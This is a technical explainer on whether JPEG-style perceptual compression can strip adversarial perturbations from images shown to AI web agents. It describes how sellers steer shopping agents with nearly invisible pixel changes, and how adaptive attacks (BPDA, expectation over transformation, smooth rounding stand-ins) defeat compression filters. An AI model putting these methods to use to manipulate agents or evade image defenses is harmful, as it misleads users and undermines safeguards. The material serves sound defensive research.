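# Perceptual compression as a filter for machine-only signals in images given to AI agents

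## What an agent reads in an image and what a perceptual codec keeps

Perceptual compression, such as JPEG, shrinks an image file by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. Engineers designed these codecs (a codec is a compressor and its decompressor) for human viewers, but for about a decade security researchers have also tried using them to filter images before a model reads them. An image can carry a machine-only signal, which is content that changes a model's output but not the judgment of a person viewing the same image. Such signals matter more now that AI agents, which take in screenshots and then click, type or buy on someone's behalf, act on pictures uploaded by strangers. If a codec keeps what people see and drops the rest, compressing every image first might remove these signals.

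Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, built a mock webshop that displayed five products of one category in a row, and had agents choose one. They altered the photo of a single product, which took up 6.7% of the page, changing each color value by at most about 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Across four open-weights models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and several system prompts, the agents picked that product in 83.7% of runs. With the original photo, they picked it in 20.7%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Seip and Hein judge that human visitors would notice nothing, or at most think the picture was low quality.

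All five products met the user's request, so the agent did its task even though the seller steered its choice. This makes the attack hard to catch afterwards, because the agent bought a shirt, as the user had asked. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, had already hijacked web agents in up to 67% of attempts by altering one image that filled less than 5% of the page.

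### From pixels to a click

Agents of this type run on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the three parts of Qwen3-VL, one of the models in the webshop test. A vision encoder cuts the screenshot into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the merger then combines each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. A language model processes these tokens together with the words of the prompt.

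Each visual token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for long texts presented as images, calculates that an image of 896 by 896 pixels therefore becomes 784 tokens. By the same calculation, the webshop page, at 960 by 540 pixels, becomes about 500 tokens, and the altered photo accounts for about 34 of them.

The language model writes its answer piece by piece, and at each step a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each visual token gets. An agent's answer is often a short passage of reasoning followed by an action, such as a click at a stated position. Qwen3-VL gives positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction, so (500, 500) is the middle of the screen whatever its size. Ordinary software outside the model converts the position to a pixel and performs the click.

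Nothing in this chain corresponds to the limits of human sight, so a difference of three levels in a pixel's blue value enters the computation like any other number. Qwen3-VL also passes features from three depths of the encoder into the early layers of the language model, which gives low-level detail a fairly direct route to the part that chooses the agent's actions.

### Perturbations, budgets and gradients

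A perturbation is a change to pixel values meant to alter a model's output. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and the budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker allows to any one of them. Papers write ε as a fraction because models usually rescale the values from 0–255 to 0–1. With ε = 8/255, a value of 128 may end up anywhere between 120 and 136, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range.

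That sounds like very little room. But the product tile in the webshop measures 157 by 220 pixels, which makes more than 100,000 color values, and the attacker may choose the change to each one separately. Many tiny changes that all push the model's internal sums the same way can add up to a large one. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) states the attacker's problem for a web agent's choice of item, in essence, as:

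maximize P[ f(x + δ) = t ] over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every color value i

Here x is the original image, δ the perturbation, f the agent and t the item the attacker wants it to choose.

Gradients make the search practical, since trying combinations at random would take far too long. The gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, a slight change to each color value would move the outcome. Neural networks are built so that one backward pass computes all of these numbers at once, a property that training also relies on. In projected gradient descent, the standard method, the attacker repeatedly nudges every value in the helpful direction and trims whatever exceeds the budget.

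Seip and Hein searched for a perturbation that draws the model's attention to the photo, on average across positions and competing products. They did not aim at a particular click because a seller cannot know where on the page the photo will appear.

Much smaller budgets can be enough against an undefended model. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) surveys defenses for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. At a budget of 1/255, CLIP's accuracy on a set of pet photographs falls from 87.4% to 1.0%.

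Computing gradients requires the model's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can build the perturbation on a public model and hope that it transfers. The evidence on transfer is mixed. Seip and Hein's photos kept nearly all their effect on three of four fine-tuned relatives of the attacked models, but left two commercial models near the clean rate. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, had more success with a different aim. They altered pictures so that public image encoders would mistake one object for another, and the confusion carried over to commercial systems. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, recommended a candy watch after they altered its photo to make encoders take it for an Apple Watch. Their attack probably transferred better because many models recognize objects in similar ways, while Seip and Hein's objective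 depends on the attention inside particular models.

The budget is only a rough measure of visibility because it caps the largest change regardless of where in the image it falls. A shift of 8 steps is invisible in gravel but may show on a clear sky. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 can be noticeable in high-resolution images.

### The hope behind the filter, and three kinds of signal

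Codecs are based on a better account of what people see, and they discard a great deal. An uncompressed color pixel takes 24 bits. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 0.78 bits per pixel for JPEG at a fairly low quality setting and 0.15 for HiFiC, a neural-network codec, at its strongest setting in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. Some of that reduction comes from lossless packing, and the rest comes from removing detail that decompression can't restore.

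The same paper makes the most optimistic case for such a filter. It argues that image classifiers pick up fragile features that attackers exploit, whereas a codec matched to human perception preserves the features that matter to people. Compression could then remove an attacker's perturbation and keep the task-relevant content.

This argument has a gap. Codec designers try to remove only what people will not miss, but they do not try to remove all of it. They want a small file, so invisible content can survive wherever it takes few bits to keep. The argument also depends on a model being able to do without the features that only machines use. If some of those features help it on ordinary images, removing them makes it less accurate.

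A further difficulty is that "what people do not see" covers only some machine-only signals. Three kinds need separate names:

- An *invisible* signal is a change too faint or too fine for a viewer to see. The altered product photo is an example, at least at the size the shop displays it.
- An *unnoticed* signal is there on the screen, but people overlook it or cannot read it. Text one shade darker than its background would qualify, as would lettering so blurred that it looks like dirt, provided a model can still read it.
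- A *visible but irrelevant* signal is something people see perfectly well and give no weight when they choose.

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) studied visible edits. It used an image generator to change the background, lighting or composition in images of products, houses, hotels and job candidates while keeping the subject the same. The edits significantly shifted the choices of leading VLMs. They also shifted people's choices in experiments with 154 participants, so only the part of the effect that people do not share counts as machine-only.

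Viewing conditions matter too. A perturbation that is invisible in a thumbnail may be merely unnoticed on a large display.

Codecs are designed around only the invisible kind of signal. Their designers test whether a viewer would object to the difference between the decompressed image and the original. A good codec therefore has to preserve a plainly visible change, such as a new background behind a watch, whatever its effect on the agent's choice. Whether an unnoticed signal survives is closer to luck, because a codec has no model of where people look or whether they can make out a word. Faint text survives or vanishes according to its contrast and size.

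### What the attacker knows, and how to score a filter

Whether a filter appears to work depends heavily on whether the attacker prepared for it. In a defense-unaware attack, the attacker does not know about the codec or other filter in front of the model, but may know the model itself in full. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defense and designs the attack to target the defense and the model together.

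Research papers more often use the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, but they define "grey-box" differently. *Shield* (2018), an early defense based on JPEG, used "gray-box" for an attacker who has the model's parameters but does not know about the defense. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attacker who knows about the codec and can run images through it but cannot compute gradients through it. Its "black-box" attacker does not know about the codec but may use the gradients of the classifier behind it.

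Seip and Hein instead apply "grey-box" to attacks on fine-tuned versions of a known model. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) applies it to a merchant who works on open models and can reach the deployed one only through its public interface. *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) already listed three conflicting definitions. A claim of grey-box robustness may therefore describe a filter that nobody tried to get around, or one that withstood a serious attempt.

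Three measures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy drop is how much a defense lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked inputs. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output or action the attacker intended.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested an agent in a webshop where only one of five products is correct. They attacked 60 pages using a budget of 64/255, large enough for people to see the perturbation but still recognize the product. Without a filter, one type of perturbation made the agent choose the attacker's product on 37 pages, an attack success rate of 61.7%. With very strong JPEG compression, which the attacker had not anticipated, the agent chose correctly on 41 of the 60 pages (a robust accuracy of 68.3%), even when each page faced the most damaging of eight perturbations.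 The compression also lowered accuracy on unattacked pages by 7.5 percentage points, equivalent to 15 extra mistakes on 200 pages.

Robust accuracy and attack success need not add up to 100%, because the agent can also pick a product that is neither correct nor the attacker's. Seip and Hein's shop has no correct product, so accuracy is undefined there. The baseline for attack success is how often the agent picks a product without any attack, which is about 20% of the time.

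The other two numbers need to be read alongside how much a filter harms performance on clean images, since a filter can defeat any attack by ruining the picture. In tests by *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), strong random noise cut attack success to 45.7%, but it also cut accuracy on clean pages to 58.5%. Lin and colleagues therefore compare filters at settings that do about the same harm to ordinary inputs.

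JPEG compression can protect a classifier much less when the attacker accounts for it. On an easy ten-class recognition test with an attack budget of 8/255, Räber, Plesner and colleagues found that one classifier with JPEG kept 98% accuracy when the attacker ignored the compression, but only 21% when the attacker took it into account. The 21% is an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. Average attack success rates can also understate the practical risk, because a seller can test several altered photos on a private copy of the model, or through a public interface, and upload only the one that works.

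## How JPEG erases some perturbations and leaves others

JPEG loses most of its information in one step, when the encoder rounds numbers to a coarse grid. A perturbation disappears if the rounded numbers are the same with or without it. Whether that happens depends on the perturbation's pattern and how coarse the grid is for that pattern, so the size of the change in pixel values is a poor predictor.

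### From pixels to rounded numbers

An encoder usually begins by converting each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value (Y) and two color values (Cb and Cr). Green counts most toward brightness and blue least: Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B. If an attacker raises only the blue value by 8, brightness rises by 0.9 and Cb by 4.

The encoder then commonly averages the color values of neighboring pixels, in pairs or in two-by-two squares, and stores one value per group. This step, called chroma subsampling, is rarely visible because people see fine color detail poorly. Hudson, Léger and colleagues (2018), in *JPEG-1 standard 25 years*, a history by members of the original development team, note that the standard requires neither the color conversion nor the subsampling. When an encoder does subsample, the averaging already erases some perturbations. If the attacker raises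 blue in one pixel and lowers it equally in another pixel of the same group, the averaged Cb value does not change.

Next, the encoder cuts each of the three planes into blocks of 8×8 values. According to Hudson and colleagues, this size suited the pictures of the late 1980s, which measured about 720×576 pixels. Blocks of 4×4 were too small to capture how neighboring pixels resemble each other, while blocks of 16×16 often contained unrelated content and took longer to compute.

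The encoder subtracts 128 from every value in the block and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. Each pattern gets a coefficient, a number for how much of it the block contains:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over all 64 positions (x,y), f(x,y) is the value at that position, and C is 1/√2 when its index is 0, and 1 otherwise. The indices u and v run from 0 to 7 and set how fine the pattern is horizontally and vertically. F(0,0), the lowest-frequency coefficient, is eight times the block's average. F(7,7) is the coefficient for the finest pattern, which looks much like a checkerboard.

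The transform loses nothing apart from tiny arithmetic errors. With this scaling it is also orthonormal, so the squares of the 64 coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the 64 pixel values. This sum is the energy of the block, or of a perturbation. The transform therefore preserves the energy of an attacker's perturbation, and the perturbation's pattern affects only how that energy is distributed among the coefficients.

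The loss comes with quantization. A table Q holds a step size for each pattern, and the encoder keeps only the nearest whole number of steps:

k(u,v) = round[ F(u,v) / Q(u,v) ]

The encoder packs these whole numbers into a file without further loss, and long runs of zeros take very little space. To reconstruct the picture, the decoder multiplies each k by its step, reverses the transform, adds 128, enlarges the color planes and converts back to red, green and blue.

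### Where the step sizes came from

The designers wanted large steps for patterns that people see poorly. The contrast sensitivity function describes how well people see each pattern. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) defines it by the smallest contrast at which a person can detect a simple pattern, such as stripes, on a uniform background. Sensitivity is the inverse of that contrast, and it depends on how fine the pattern is. This fineness, called spatial frequency, is measured in cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of the visual field. *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle* notes that sensitivity to brightness patterns peaks at middle frequencies. The peak lies at roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree, and near 60 cycles per degree people see only uniform gray.

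The JPEG team turned this into a table by experiment. Hudson and colleagues recount that researchers in three European laboratories looked for the smallest amplitude at which each of the 64 patterns became visible under standardized viewing conditions, and used that amplitude as the step. The published standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) includes one table for brightness and one for color, both only as examples. The brightness steps range from 10 for a broad pattern to 121 for a fine one. In the color table, 51 of the 64 steps are 99.

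Watson, Solomon and colleagues (1994), in *DCT Basis Function Visibility*, made similar measurements at NASA. An observer watched two short intervals and had to say which one contained a single DCT pattern on a gray background. The researchers adjusted the contrast until the answers were right 82% of the time. In a part of the study with one observer, the finest stripes needed about 3.3 times the contrast of the broadest ones.

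They also varied the viewing distance. The finest stripes in a block have 14 cycles per degree when 32 pixels fill one degree, but 28 when the viewer is twice as far away. A table fitted to one distance is therefore wrong at another. Ahumada and Watson built a model that predicts visibility from the display's brightness, the pixel size and the viewing distance, so that engineers could design tables for other situations. Most software still starts from a fixed table whatever the screen, so on today's denser displays it preserves some fine patterns that no one can see at a normal distance.

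A fixed table also ignores the picture itself. Watson, in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*, explains that a pattern is harder to see on top of a similar pattern, an effect known as masking. His rule for the visible threshold m of a coefficient c is

m = max( t, |c|^w · t^(1−w) )

where t is the threshold on plain gray and w, typically about 0.7, sets the strength of the masking. If the original pattern is ten times its own threshold, people miss changes up to about five times as large as they would on plain gray. Watson and colleagues later estimated w at only 0.4 for their one observer, which would make the factor 2.5. Either way, a perturbation hidden in gravel or fabric can exceed JPEG's step for that pattern and still escape a viewer.

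People are also poor at seeing very gradual changes in brightness, but JPEG tends to preserve them. It records a drift across several hundred pixels only as slightly different averages in neighboring blocks, and it stores those averages fairly precisely. Attacks that concentrate on low frequencies exploit this.

Users rarely edit the table. They choose a quality factor q from 1 to 100, and the software scales the whole table to match. The most common formula, used in the open-source graphics library Skia, sets a percentage S = 5000/q for q below 50 and S = 200 − 2q otherwise. The software multiplies each step by S percent, rounds the result, and keeps it between 1 and 255. Quality 50 uses the example table unchanged, quality 75 halves the steps, and quality 100 makes every step 1. Watson calls such factors ad hoc because multiplying every step by the same number does not give the best-looking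 picture for a given file size. Some programs also use their own tables, so the same quality number can mean different amounts of compression.

### Two perturbations with the same budget

Suppose an attacker adds 2 to the brightness of all 64 pixels in a block. The average rises by 2, so the lowest coefficient rises by 8 × 2 = 16, and no other coefficient changes. At quality 50, the step for that coefficient is also 16, so its rounded value goes up by one whatever the original value was, and the decoder restores the full shift of 2 in every pixel.

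Now suppose the attacker adds 2 to half of the pixels and subtracts 2 from the other half, in a checkerboard. The largest change to any pixel is again 2, and the energy is again 64 × 2² = 256, but the energy now lies in the fine patterns. About two-thirds of it goes into F(7,7), which changes by 13.1, and the rest spreads over 15 other coefficients, none of which changes by more than 4.7. The step for F(7,7) is 99, so values below 49.5 in magnitude round to zero. In a smooth part of a photograph, where the clean coefficients are near zero, rounding removes all 16 changes, and the decoder returns the same block as it would without the perturbation.

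The contrast between the two depends on the quality setting:

| Quality | Step for F(0,0) | Uniform shift of +2 | Step for F(7,7) | Checkerboard of ±2 on a smooth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | Survives, slightly altered | 20 | Main component survives and grows from 13.1 to 20 |
| 75 | 8 | Survives exactly | 50 | Erased |
| 50 | 16 | Survives exactly | 99 | Erased |
| 20 | 40 | Becomes a shift of 5 in about 40% of blocks | 248 | Erased |

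At quality 90, compression strengthens the main part of the checkerboard, because 13.1 is more than half the step of 20 and so rounds up to 20. At quality 20, the uniform shift of 2 levels is smaller than one step, and most blocks lose it. The rest shift by 5 levels, which makes the perturbation patchy but keeps the average shift at 2 across a picture with varied content.

### When a small change crosses a rounding boundary

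The last case follows from a general property of rounding. Let d be a change smaller than the step Q. If the clean coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the change has probability d/Q of pushing it across one, which moves the restored coefficient by a whole step. The average change is therefore still d, but it comes from fewer, larger changes.

Changing a single pixel by one level can be enough to push a coefficient across a rounding boundary. The broadest horizontal wave pattern has a step of 11 at quality 50, so the boundary between zero steps and one step is at 5.5. If a block's clean coefficient is 5.4, raising one pixel at the left edge by one level adds 0.17, and the resulting 5.57 rounds up to one step. After decompression, the left side of the block is about 2 levels brighter than it would be without the change and the right side about 2 levels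 darker, and the energy of the change has grown from 1 to 121.

Rounding reliably removes small changes only where the clean coefficients lie well away from a boundary. In photographs, most high-frequency coefficients are close to zero, in the middle of the widest intervals, so JPEG erases a checkerboard on a clear sky. Dense texture and sharp lettering produce larger coefficients at those frequencies, and more of them lie near a boundary. The same checkerboard would survive in part wherever the clean F(7,7) was, say, 40, because 40 + 13.1 rounds to one step instead of zero.

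Unless attackers know about the codec, they cross such boundaries only by chance. Knowing about it lets them search for the boundaries and for other weaknesses in the filter.

### Early tests on image classifiers

The first experiments tested attacks that did not account for compression. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) reasoned that classifiers are trained almost entirely on JPEG images, and that a perturbation probably makes an image unlike anything a JPEG file could contain, and so unlike the training images. Compressing the image again might make it resemble them again.

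They tested OverFeat, an early neural network for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, on the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection. The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every color value by the maximum allowed amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. They then compressed each image at JPEG quality 75.

| Budget | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after attack and JPEG |
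|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Accuracy on the original images was 58%, so JPEG recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget but only about 16% at the largest. Dziugaite and colleagues considered even the largest perturbations barely visible to an untrained eye, and concluded that compression was far from a solution.

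They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped. For each attacked image, they took the changes JPEG had made to its values, shuffled them into random positions and added them back. Accuracy fell to 7%, from 23% without any treatment. The benefit at this budget therefore came from the particular changes JPEG makes, not their size.

Dziugaite and colleagues did not know why JPEG reversed small perturbations but not larger ones, but the step sizes may explain it. If a perturbation changes each pixel's brightness by ε levels and spreads its energy evenly over the 64 patterns, a typical coefficient also changes by ε. At quality 75, the smallest step in the standard table is 5, so a change of 1 is less than half a step for every pattern. A change of 5 exceeds half a step for 13 of the 64 patterns, and a change of 10 for 23. These are the broad patterns, which have small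 steps. Real perturbations are less evenly spread, but the share that survives should grow with ε in much the same way.

*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) supports this account, attributing the gain in accuracy mainly to the suppression of high frequencies. JPEG2000, a later standard, did better than JPEG in these tests, especially at strong compression.

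In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) compared JPEG at quality 75 with four other image treatments: averaging the classifier's predictions over random crops; reducing the number of levels each color value could take; discarding random pixels and filling the gaps as smoothly as possible; and image quilting, which replaces small patches with similar ones from clean photographs. They computed four kinds of attack against ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, with full access to the network but no knowledge of the treatment.

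Treating images at test time helped only partly. With random crops, ResNet-50 classified 40–60% of attacked images correctly, against a ceiling of 76% on clean ones. The network had seen random crops during training but none of the other treatments, so unfamiliar artifacts, rather than the attack, may have caused some of its mistakes. Guo and colleagues therefore retrained it on treated images, and every defense became much more accurate.

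That gain is hard to interpret because the attacked images were still designed to fool the original network, and perturbations are often less effective on a different one. The researchers then attacked the retrained networks directly, again without including the treatment in the attack. JPEG and the reduction of color levels gave little protection, while networks using the other three defenses still classified up to half of the images correctly. Retraining on JPEG images had therefore adapted the network to compression without making it robust to attack.

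Guo and colleagues attributed the success of their better defenses largely to randomness, which JPEG lacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) aimed to circumvent such defenses, but its tests on another classifier reproduced the group's figures for attackers unaware of the defense.

### Retraining and random quality in SHIELD

*Shield*, from Georgia Tech and Intel, added randomness to JPEG compression. It uses four copies of a version of ResNet-50, each retrained on images compressed at a different quality (20, 40, 60 or 80). For each new image, the system picks one of these qualities at random for every 8×8 block, and the four networks vote on the class. An attacker therefore cannot tell in advance which quality a given block will get. Mixing qualities is also meant to keep some blocks sharp enough to recognize while others lose more of the perturbation.

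The tests used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker knew the original network but not the compression or the retrained networks. The table shows percent accuracy for SHIELD and for plain JPEG in front of the original network. The fast gradient attack and its repeated version moved each value in steps of 4 levels. The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.

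| Defense | No attack | DeepFool | Fast gradient | Repeated fast gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 9.8 | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 44.0 | 52.5 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 50.5 | 61.5 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 55.8 | 62.4 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 65.6 |

The paper's headline figure, that its methods eliminate up to 98% of such attacks, comes from the DeepFool results and means that JPEG restored 98% of the accuracy lost to the attack. But DeepFool stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, and its perturbations here had only 0.2% of the image's magnitude, on average a fraction of one brightness level per pixel. Almost any disturbance therefore restores the correct answer. JPEG did so at quality 100, where every quantization step is 1, and replacing each pixel with the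 median of its neighborhood restored accuracy to 70.4%.

SHIELD restored about 71% of the accuracy lost to the fast gradient attack. Its accuracy under attack was nearly 9 points higher than that of plain JPEG at quality 50, with about the same accuracy on clean images. Some of this advantage may again have come from the change of network. SHIELD's accuracy fell to 48.6% at a perturbation budget of 8 levels.

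At quality 100, accuracy against the fast gradient attack rose from 18.4% to 44.0%, even though quantization steps of 1 barely change a perturbation of 4 levels. Chroma subsampling probably caused most of this gain, since it discards fine color variation at every quality setting. If so, more than half of plain JPEG's benefit at quality 20 did not come from the quantization table.

The table's basis in human vision did not give JPEG much advantage over ordinary smoothing either. *Shield* also tested total variation denoising, which evens out small differences between neighboring pixels and uses no model of what people see. At its strongest setting, it scored 69.1% on clean images, 53.6% against the fast gradient attack and 62.4% against the repeated version. JPEG at quality 30 scored 70.1%, 53.5% and 62.5%. The clearest difference was in speed, with JPEG running at least 22 times faster.

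### The price of lower quality

Compressing images at JPEG quality 100 lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points and raised its accuracy against the fast gradient attack by 25.6 points. Reducing quality from 100 to 20 lowered clean accuracy by another 7.2 points and raised accuracy against the attack by only 11.8 more. Lower quality did not help against DeepFool, because compression at quality 100 had already removed the perturbation and stronger compression only damaged the image further.

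Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If every mistake counts the same, the first step reduces total errors once about 2.4% of images carry the fast gradient perturbation, and the second does so only once about 38% do. Few systems face attacks that often, but mistakes rarely matter equally. An ordinary error may mislabel a photograph at random, while a successful attack gives the attacker some control over when the system fails and sometimes over what it does instead.

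Retraining a network on compressed images reduces the accuracy it loses at low JPEG quality. *Shield* reported that retraining raised accuracy by more than 7 points against large perturbations, and that each retrained network did best at the compression level it had trained on. An operator who wants to compress heavily therefore has to choose the level before training, or keep several networks as SHIELD does. This is feasible for someone running a small classifier, but much harder for someone who rents access to a large vision-language model and can change only the images sent to it.

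## How attackers optimize through a codec

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that didn't account for JPEG compression. An attacker who knows about the compression wants the gradient through both the codec and the model, but JPEG's rounding step seems to make that gradient useless.

### Why rounding seems to block the search

The gradient of a chain of computations is a product of the slopes of its steps. Most of JPEG causes no trouble, because the color conversion, the averaging of color values and the DCT are all weighted sums with fixed slopes, but rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. With a step of 16, for example, coefficients of 20 and 20.1 both round to one step, so the slope between them is zero. The only exceptions are the boundaries, where the output jumps and has no slope. Multiplying by zero makes the whole product zero, so the attacker's software calculates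 that changing the pixels has no effect. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which describes a way to perturb personal photos so that others cannot use them to make deepfakes, calls this a "gradient deadlock".

A zero slope, however, shows only that tiny changes have no effect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an ordinary classifier whose output scores are rounded to an extremely fine grid. The rounding makes the slope zero or undefined, but the classifier gives practically the same answers and is just as easy to fool. An attacker can recover the slope by comparing the outputs for two inputs a little further apart.

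JPEG does the same on a coarser grid. As a coefficient grows, its rounded value stays flat and then jumps, but over several jumps it rises at the same average rate as the coefficient. The attacker only needs a way to follow that average rise instead of the flat stretches.

### A smooth stand-in for rounding

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, built a copy of JPEG in which a function with a usable slope takes the place of rounding:

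r(x) = [x] + (x − [x])³

Here x is a coefficient divided by its step, and [x] is the nearest whole number. The result never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. The slope is 3(x − [x])², which is 0.75 right next to a rounding boundary but only 0.03 when x is 0.1 away from a whole number. The gradient is therefore weighted towards coefficients that a small change can move across a boundary.

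They computed perturbations with this copy and tested them with ordinary JPEG, using a ResNet-50 classifier and 1,000 ImageNet photos. In the hardest test, an attack succeeded only if the classifier gave one particular wrong answer out of 1,000 classes. The table shows how often that happened at a budget of 7/255.

| Source of the attacker's gradient | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
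|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Classifier with JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four versions combined | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

A perturbation built for quality 25 was nearly useless at other settings, even against the undefended classifier. Even so, keeping the quality setting secret may not stop an attacker. When Shin and Song combined the gradients from all four versions, one perturbation worked on most images at every setting, and it did slightly better at quality 25 than the perturbation built for that quality alone.

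The paper's headline figure, a 691-fold increase in success, means little because it compares 69.1% with 0.1%, which is a single image out of 1,000. JPEG at quality 25 still stopped this attacker on about three images in ten, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 70.7% to 60.2%. However, the attacker's search used only ten gradient steps.

### The real codec forward, a substitute backward

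Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a method that does not require a smooth copy of the codec. They called it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real codec and the real model, exactly as the defender would, and uses a substitute for the codec only when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute assumes that the codec changes nothing:

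gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

Here g is the codec and f the model. In effect, the attacker computes the model's gradient on the decompressed picture and applies it to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the search usually needs more steps but still makes progress. The exact forward pass is important, since using the approximation in both directions made the attack many times weaker or useless against some other defenses.

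The approximation works because decompressed images resemble the originals. A codec needs this property to be usable as a filter, so a codec that leaves ordinary pictures intact is easy to approximate in this way.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against the image treatments that Guo and colleagues had proposed, including JPEG. At the smallest budget in the original tests, the attack cut accuracy for the strongest treatment from over 60% to zero and produced the attacker's chosen wrong class every time. *Feature Distillation* (2018) used the attack code released by Athalye and colleagues on JPEG itself, and reports accuracy under attack of 0% at quality 75 and 45% at quality 10. Quality 10 also cut accuracy on clean images from 78% to 61%, which the paper describes as unacceptable.

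Better substitutes make the attack stronger. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues compared several attacks on a ResNet-50 behind JPEG, which classified 70.3% of unattacked images correctly:

| Attack | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores JPEG | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| BPDA, assuming JPEG changes nothing | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Gradient of a smooth version of JPEG | 8.7% | 5.2% |
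| BPDA with a network trained to imitate JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The simplest form of BPDA probably did worst of the three adaptive attacks because it treats all wave patterns alike. It uses part of the budget on fine patterns that JPEG erases, whereas the gradient of an imitation network can reflect which patterns survive.

### Averaging over random choices

A defender can also vary the codec's settings at random, as SHIELD does with its four quality levels. A gradient computed for one random draw may then point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) handles this by computing gradients for a sample of draws and following their average. It relies on a simple identity, in which t is a random treatment of the image and E is the average over treatments:

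∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

The attacker needs to know which random transformations the defender might apply, but not which one it will apply to a given image. Athalye and colleagues defeated Guo and colleagues' random crops with EoT alone. They combined EoT with BPDA to defeat the two treatments that were both random and hard to differentiate. They also attacked a defense that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had called an attack over a larger set of random choices computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. EoT reduced this to zero with a perturbation limit of 8/255, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier failed on all ten random draws.

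Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net, a defense that discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its accuracy was 35% against BPDA alone and 15% when they also averaged each gradient over many random draws.

Shin and Song's combined attack is similar but uses four fixed settings instead of random ones. SHIELD picks a quality separately for every block, and the enormous number of possible combinations makes it harder to cover, but EoT needs only a sample of them. SHIELD's published tests did not include such an attack.

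Randomness can also help an attacker who gets several attempts. If a perturbation works on one random draw in ten, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of working at least once in ten attempts. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomized classifier that misclassified even unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so anyone could defeat it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake.

### Gradient masking and the checks that expose it

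Gradient masking makes a defense look robust by disrupting the signal attackers use to search for attacks, even though effective attacks may still exist. It was common among early defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Running an attack longer can show whether it stopped too early. In tests by Räber and colleagues, an attack using a smooth version of JPEG left 5.2% accuracy at 8/255 after ten steps. It left 0.02% after 400 steps on a sample of 5,000 images, so the 5.2% mostly reflected an unfinished search.

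Testers can also raise the budget until no defense could work. At a budget of half the full pixel range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat gray, which no classifier can tell apart. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues studied still scored nearly 40% accuracy at that budget, because a numerically unstable calculation spoiled the gradients. After they bypassed that calculation and strengthened the search, accuracy at the ordinary budget of 8/255 fell below 5%, from the 57% its designers had reported.

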